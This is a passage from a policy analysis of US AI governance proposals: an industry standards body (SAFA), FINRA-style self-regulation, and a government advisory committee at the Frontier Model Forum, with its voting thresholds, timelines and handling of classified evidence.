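The White House was reviewing the Bessent plan in July, before President Trump had seen it. Officials then circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The plan may have changed, since Gadinis describes the Treasury's version in September as reporting to a Treasury official rather than the SEC.

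Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the delay to weak support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had also publicly opposed the idea, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. On September 14, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later, he signed the voluntary September commitment.

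The White House had meanwhile told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, 李 reports. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). No launch had become public by early December.

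SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI. They had discussed well-known candidates for its top jobs, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not formally approached all of them. A former official leading SAFA might reassure the public but would not represent the government.

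The FARO, the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks, and Thomas's and Hassabis's plans remained proposals, although SAFA takes up some of the same ideas. The FRONTIER Act had not become law. Senator John Thune wanted a federal office with the power to block a model's release, according to Gadinis, but Congress had not created one.

### What the think tanks object to

Steele, writing for the Roosevelt Institute, warns against locking in a few incumbents to the public's detriment. FINRA's record also gives some reason to worry about leniency. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", FINRA labeled none. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, thought at least 13 deserved the label.

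Thomas replies that FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body would have perhaps a dozen, so a supervisor could watch each one closely. He also thinks the cost of compliance would hardly deter companies that already spend billions on computing. His answer is good for the biggest developers but weaker for companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to use. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would shut open-source developers out of setting standards, according to 李, and the three founding companies would decide which models count as "frontier".

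In Brookings' *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) stresses that AI labs need to make decisions in the public interest. A private body can probably best meet that need by having a majority of independent governors, as in Thomas's plan. But no board can solve the problem raised in Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, which is that the administration could ignore any new framework and use export controls again, as it did to shut down Anthropic's models in June.

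The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to give reasons for each order, which would expire after 45 or 90 days and be subject to court review. An administration could still cite a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, so Brookings' demand for limits on export controls would still matter. A company that followed advice an official gave at a forum would have even less protection.

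In an essay for the Cato Institute, Frazier proposes to avoid the drift toward federal control that he sees in FINRA by splitting the work among several private bodies, each under an agency that already has expertise in the subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a minimum level of testing for all of them. Either only a public agency could block a release, or a private body's decision to block one would take effect only after the agency had reviewed it.

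The drawback is that the same few developers would have to deal with several testers, and one model can pose both kinds of risk. Frazier acknowledges that companies might also look for the most lenient body. The best reply to Frazier's preference for stronger public control is Thomas's practical point that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency high salaries, industry funding and fast procedures, but has never given one all three, while it has repeatedly created private regulators that have them. This does not answer Morgan's objection that FINRA is unconstitutional, which would also apply to Thomas's body.

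In July three writers for the Council on Foreign Relations called a FINRA-style body a reasonable idea with five unsolved problems. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, ask:

- how evaluators can be independent if the industry pays them
- who will handle findings that are themselves national secrets
- why allies and the public would trust an American industry body
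- whether companies must give access to their models
- how to certify safety when nobody has a settled way to measure it

Critics compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. The comparison is only partly fair, because an issuer could switch to a friendlier rating agency, while a developer could not leave a single compulsory body. The criticism applies more to the FRONTIER Act, under which each large developer would hire its own verifier. However, the government would license the verifiers, and auditors would report to Congress every year on their independence.

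Nguyen and colleagues propose funding safety specifications entirely from outside the industry. That would reduce conflicts of interest, but somebody has to provide the money. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so CAISI's entire $10 million budget would cover about ten of them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues for letting companies pay for evaluators and equipment while the government keeps the final say over binding rules. An advisory seat would not give the government that final say.

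### An advisory committee for the Frontier Model Forum

Most of these plans need an act of Congress. A government committee at the Forum, similar to ICANN's GAC, would need only the companies' consent and some willing governments. Its value would depend largely on the details.

**Membership.** The committee could start with governments that test frontier models themselves, such as the United States and Britain, so that its members would have information that didn't come from the companies. The United States could send officials from two agencies to make capture harder. Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats on a new standards body for allied governments and public interest groups. At the Forum, public interest groups could write their own advice separately, so that they could not outvote the governments as they can at GIFCT.

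Officials would need the draft standard, the test results behind it (including unfavorable ones) and the alternatives members rejected. If a company withheld something, the Forum would have to record the refusal and the reason.

**Timing.** ICANN has no deadline for its talks with governments, and the dispute over auctions took 19 months. An AI forum could set a timetable such as this:

1. On day 0, the Forum sends the committee a draft and the evidence behind it.
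2. By day 30, the committee gives its advice and reasons in writing.
3. By day 50, the board accepts the advice or says exactly which parts it disagrees with and why.
4. By day 80, the two sides finish one round of talks and the board takes a final vote.
5. By day 90, the Forum publishes the advice, the reply and each company's vote.

Ninety days would be faster than the 240 days the SEC took on FINRA's expungement rule, but too slow for an attack in progress. The board could have 72 hours to reply to urgent warnings, the same limit the FRONTIER Act sets for a verifier's referral.

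The board would have to publish reasons that address the evidence, not just say that it had "considered" the advice. The committee could publish a short dissent. No member could call a standard government-backed without the agencies' written consent. The Forum could delay publishing details that would help an attacker, but it would have to disclose immediately that it had rejected advice.

The arrangement would end after two years unless both sides renewed it. Until then, the companies could not change the committee's rights on their own, as GIFCT's board apparently can. Officials could leave at any time and publish their reasons. Without that right, an agency would have to keep lending its name to the Forum even if the companies had rejected all its advice.

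### How many votes a rejection should take

If each of the Forum's six member companies had one vote, ICANN's 60 percent threshold would require four votes to reject the advice, the same number as a simple majority or a two-thirds threshold. Any three companies could then prevent a rejection. A 75 percent threshold would require five votes, so any two companies could do so.

The effect changes if a company joins or stands aside because of a conflict of interest:

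| Companies counted | Ordinary majority | 60 percent | Two-thirds | 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

If xAI joined, ICANN's rule would require one more vote than a simple majority, but that difference would disappear if an eighth company joined. It would be simpler to require all but one of the companies to agree to a rejection, however many companies there are.

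Even a 75 percent rule would seldom change the result. With six companies, it matters only when exactly four want to reject the advice. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of doing so, that would happen in 15 of 64 cases, or about 23 percent. If each had a 90 percent chance, it would happen about 10 percent of the time. The companies' views are unlikely to be independent, though. If the same delay would cost all six money, they would probably all vote against it.

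The charter also has to cover a deadlock that ICANN's rule does not resolve. If four companies oppose a stricter test and two support it, the four fall short of the 75 percent needed to reject the advice, but the two are too few to adopt it. The Forum could then publish both versions and have each company state which one it will follow. Separate statements would carry less antitrust risk than a joint promise, and customers could see which companies had chosen the weaker test.

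### What the Forum's decisions can change

The voting threshold matters less than whether the board's decisions are binding. ICANN and FINRA make decisions that their participants must obey, while the Forum mostly publishes methods and helps its members share information. If officials persuaded all six companies to adopt a stricter testing standard, each could still release a model that didn't meet it, and xAI would not have been part of the discussion.

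A Forum document could have more effect if others relied on it. Thomas suggests that the government buy AI only from companies that comply with standards CAISI has approved. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to include widely accepted industry practices and methods in their safety frameworks. If the bill passed, a standard that the Forum wrote in 2026 could help determine what the law required in 2028, although Commerce would also set minimum requirements. Officials would therefore have good reason to comment on the draft.

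SAFA could make a seat at the Forum less useful. 李 describes SAFA as having more power than the Forum to put standards into practice, possibly by running tests itself. If companies move their serious negotiations to SAFA, government advisers at the Forum will miss them. If SAFA's three founders had one vote each, a simple majority, 60 percent and two-thirds would all require two votes, while 75 percent would require all three. Under a 75 percent threshold, a single company that agreed with the officials could therefore prevent a rejection.

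### Foreign governments and secret findings

A committee with only American officials would be easier to run, since all six companies are American and some of the evidence is secret. But foreign governments have reasons not to trust it. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would readily accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards.

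ICANN's definition of consensus would give the US government a lot of power on a small committee. If eight governments advised the Forum and one formal objection removed the advice's special weight, Washington could protect its companies from anything the other seven wanted. Letting advice keep its weight despite one objection would prevent this. The companies might still follow Washington, because it can use export controls against them, but the other governments' disagreement would be on record.

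Secrecy is a harder problem. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot get the US security clearances that sensitive cyber and biological testing would require. In June the US government went further and barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models. It could presumably object to an allied official seeing detailed results from a similar model at the Forum.

The best available approach is to separate the information into levels from the start. Nguyen and colleagues propose three: unclassified ratings, findings that stay confidential to the lab, and classified details of what a model can do. Every government on the committee could see the ratings, and those that accepted confidentiality rules could also see some of the confidential findings. A small group with clearances would handle the rest. If a decision depended on classified evidence, a cleared reviewer could tell the board whether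 the evidence supported the official's conclusion without revealing how the government knew.

Under this arrangement, allies would give advice based on partial evidence, and they might decide that the seat was not worth much. They could still test models through their own institutes and compare results. Under Google's framework, each country would eventually test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals, according to Thomas. Government testers would first have to trust one another's methods, and a committee might help build that trust even if the companies ignored its advice.

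### Whether a seat would delay a law

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, warns that weak regulation can do as much harm as none. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, it describes the danger as a federal law that requires some basic disclosures, prevents states from demanding more, and makes business as usual look legitimate. An advisory seat could not override state law, but companies could cite the seat as a reason for Congress to wait.

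The White House has already used self-regulation as a reason to wait, according to 李's account of its message to the three labs, so the concern is more than theoretical. But the draft order stalled before SAFA took shape, and no government had a seat at the Forum. Opposition from powerful executives and from within the administration was enough to stop it. A seat might add to the delay, but it would hardly be the main cause.

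Voluntary work can also help prepare for a law. Gadinis argues that the European Union largely copied its AI Act from governance systems that companies had already built. He has a book about such systems, so he may be inclined to see their influence, but legislators need something to start from. The EU also made removal of terrorist content compulsory after companies had set up GIFCT, so a voluntary body need not prevent legislation. Ninety-day records of what officials requested and why companies refused would be more useful to Congress than another set of general principles.

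*Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that self-regulation will be a main part of US AI governance in the near term, because courts have weakened federal agencies and AI policy changes with each administration. If so, the realistic alternative to an advisory seat over the next year or two may be private standards written without official comment, rather than a strong law. The two-year limit would then force both sides to reconsider the arrangement as Congress's position became clearer.

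### The case for adopting it

An advisory committee could start within months and give companies facts they don't have. When CAISI showed OpenAI that an attack on ChatGPT Agent worked, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day without a legal order. A shared standard could be fixed in the same way if a government found that a test all six companies used was missing a dangerous ability. All six would learn about the problem at the same time, and each would have its own reasons to want a better test. Officials would also see how the industry was defining "safe" before those definitions appeared in contracts or laws.

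This depends on officials having their own evidence, and CAISI is poorly placed to supply it steadily. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. The case also depends on officials seeing drafts while companies are still willing to change them, and on somebody using the finished standards. If those conditions hold, the committee could be useful even without the 75 percent rule, because companies don't need a special vote to accept advice that helps them.

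### The case against adopting it

The companies would still make every decision that costs them money, but the result would carry the government's name. Advice is least likely to work when officials want a delay or a test that the companies already understand but don't want to pay for. Officials might also spend scarce staff time on meetings that changed nothing.

The government can also give much of the same advice without a seat. While the Forum's jailbreak framework is open for comment, CAISI could publish its criticisms, ask for a written answer and see what changed in the next version. CAISI would not see the early drafts and confidential test results, but it would avoid endorsing the Forum, and outsiders could read and judge the exchange.

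This objection is strongest if officials cannot dissent in public, if legislators treat the committee as a substitute for a law, or if the Forum's standards stay optional and little used. It is much weaker if the seat gives officials important evidence they could not get through CAISI's own agreements with developers. The Forum could show this before anyone negotiates a charter by giving a few government testers one draft standard and the full results behind it, then publishing what changed.
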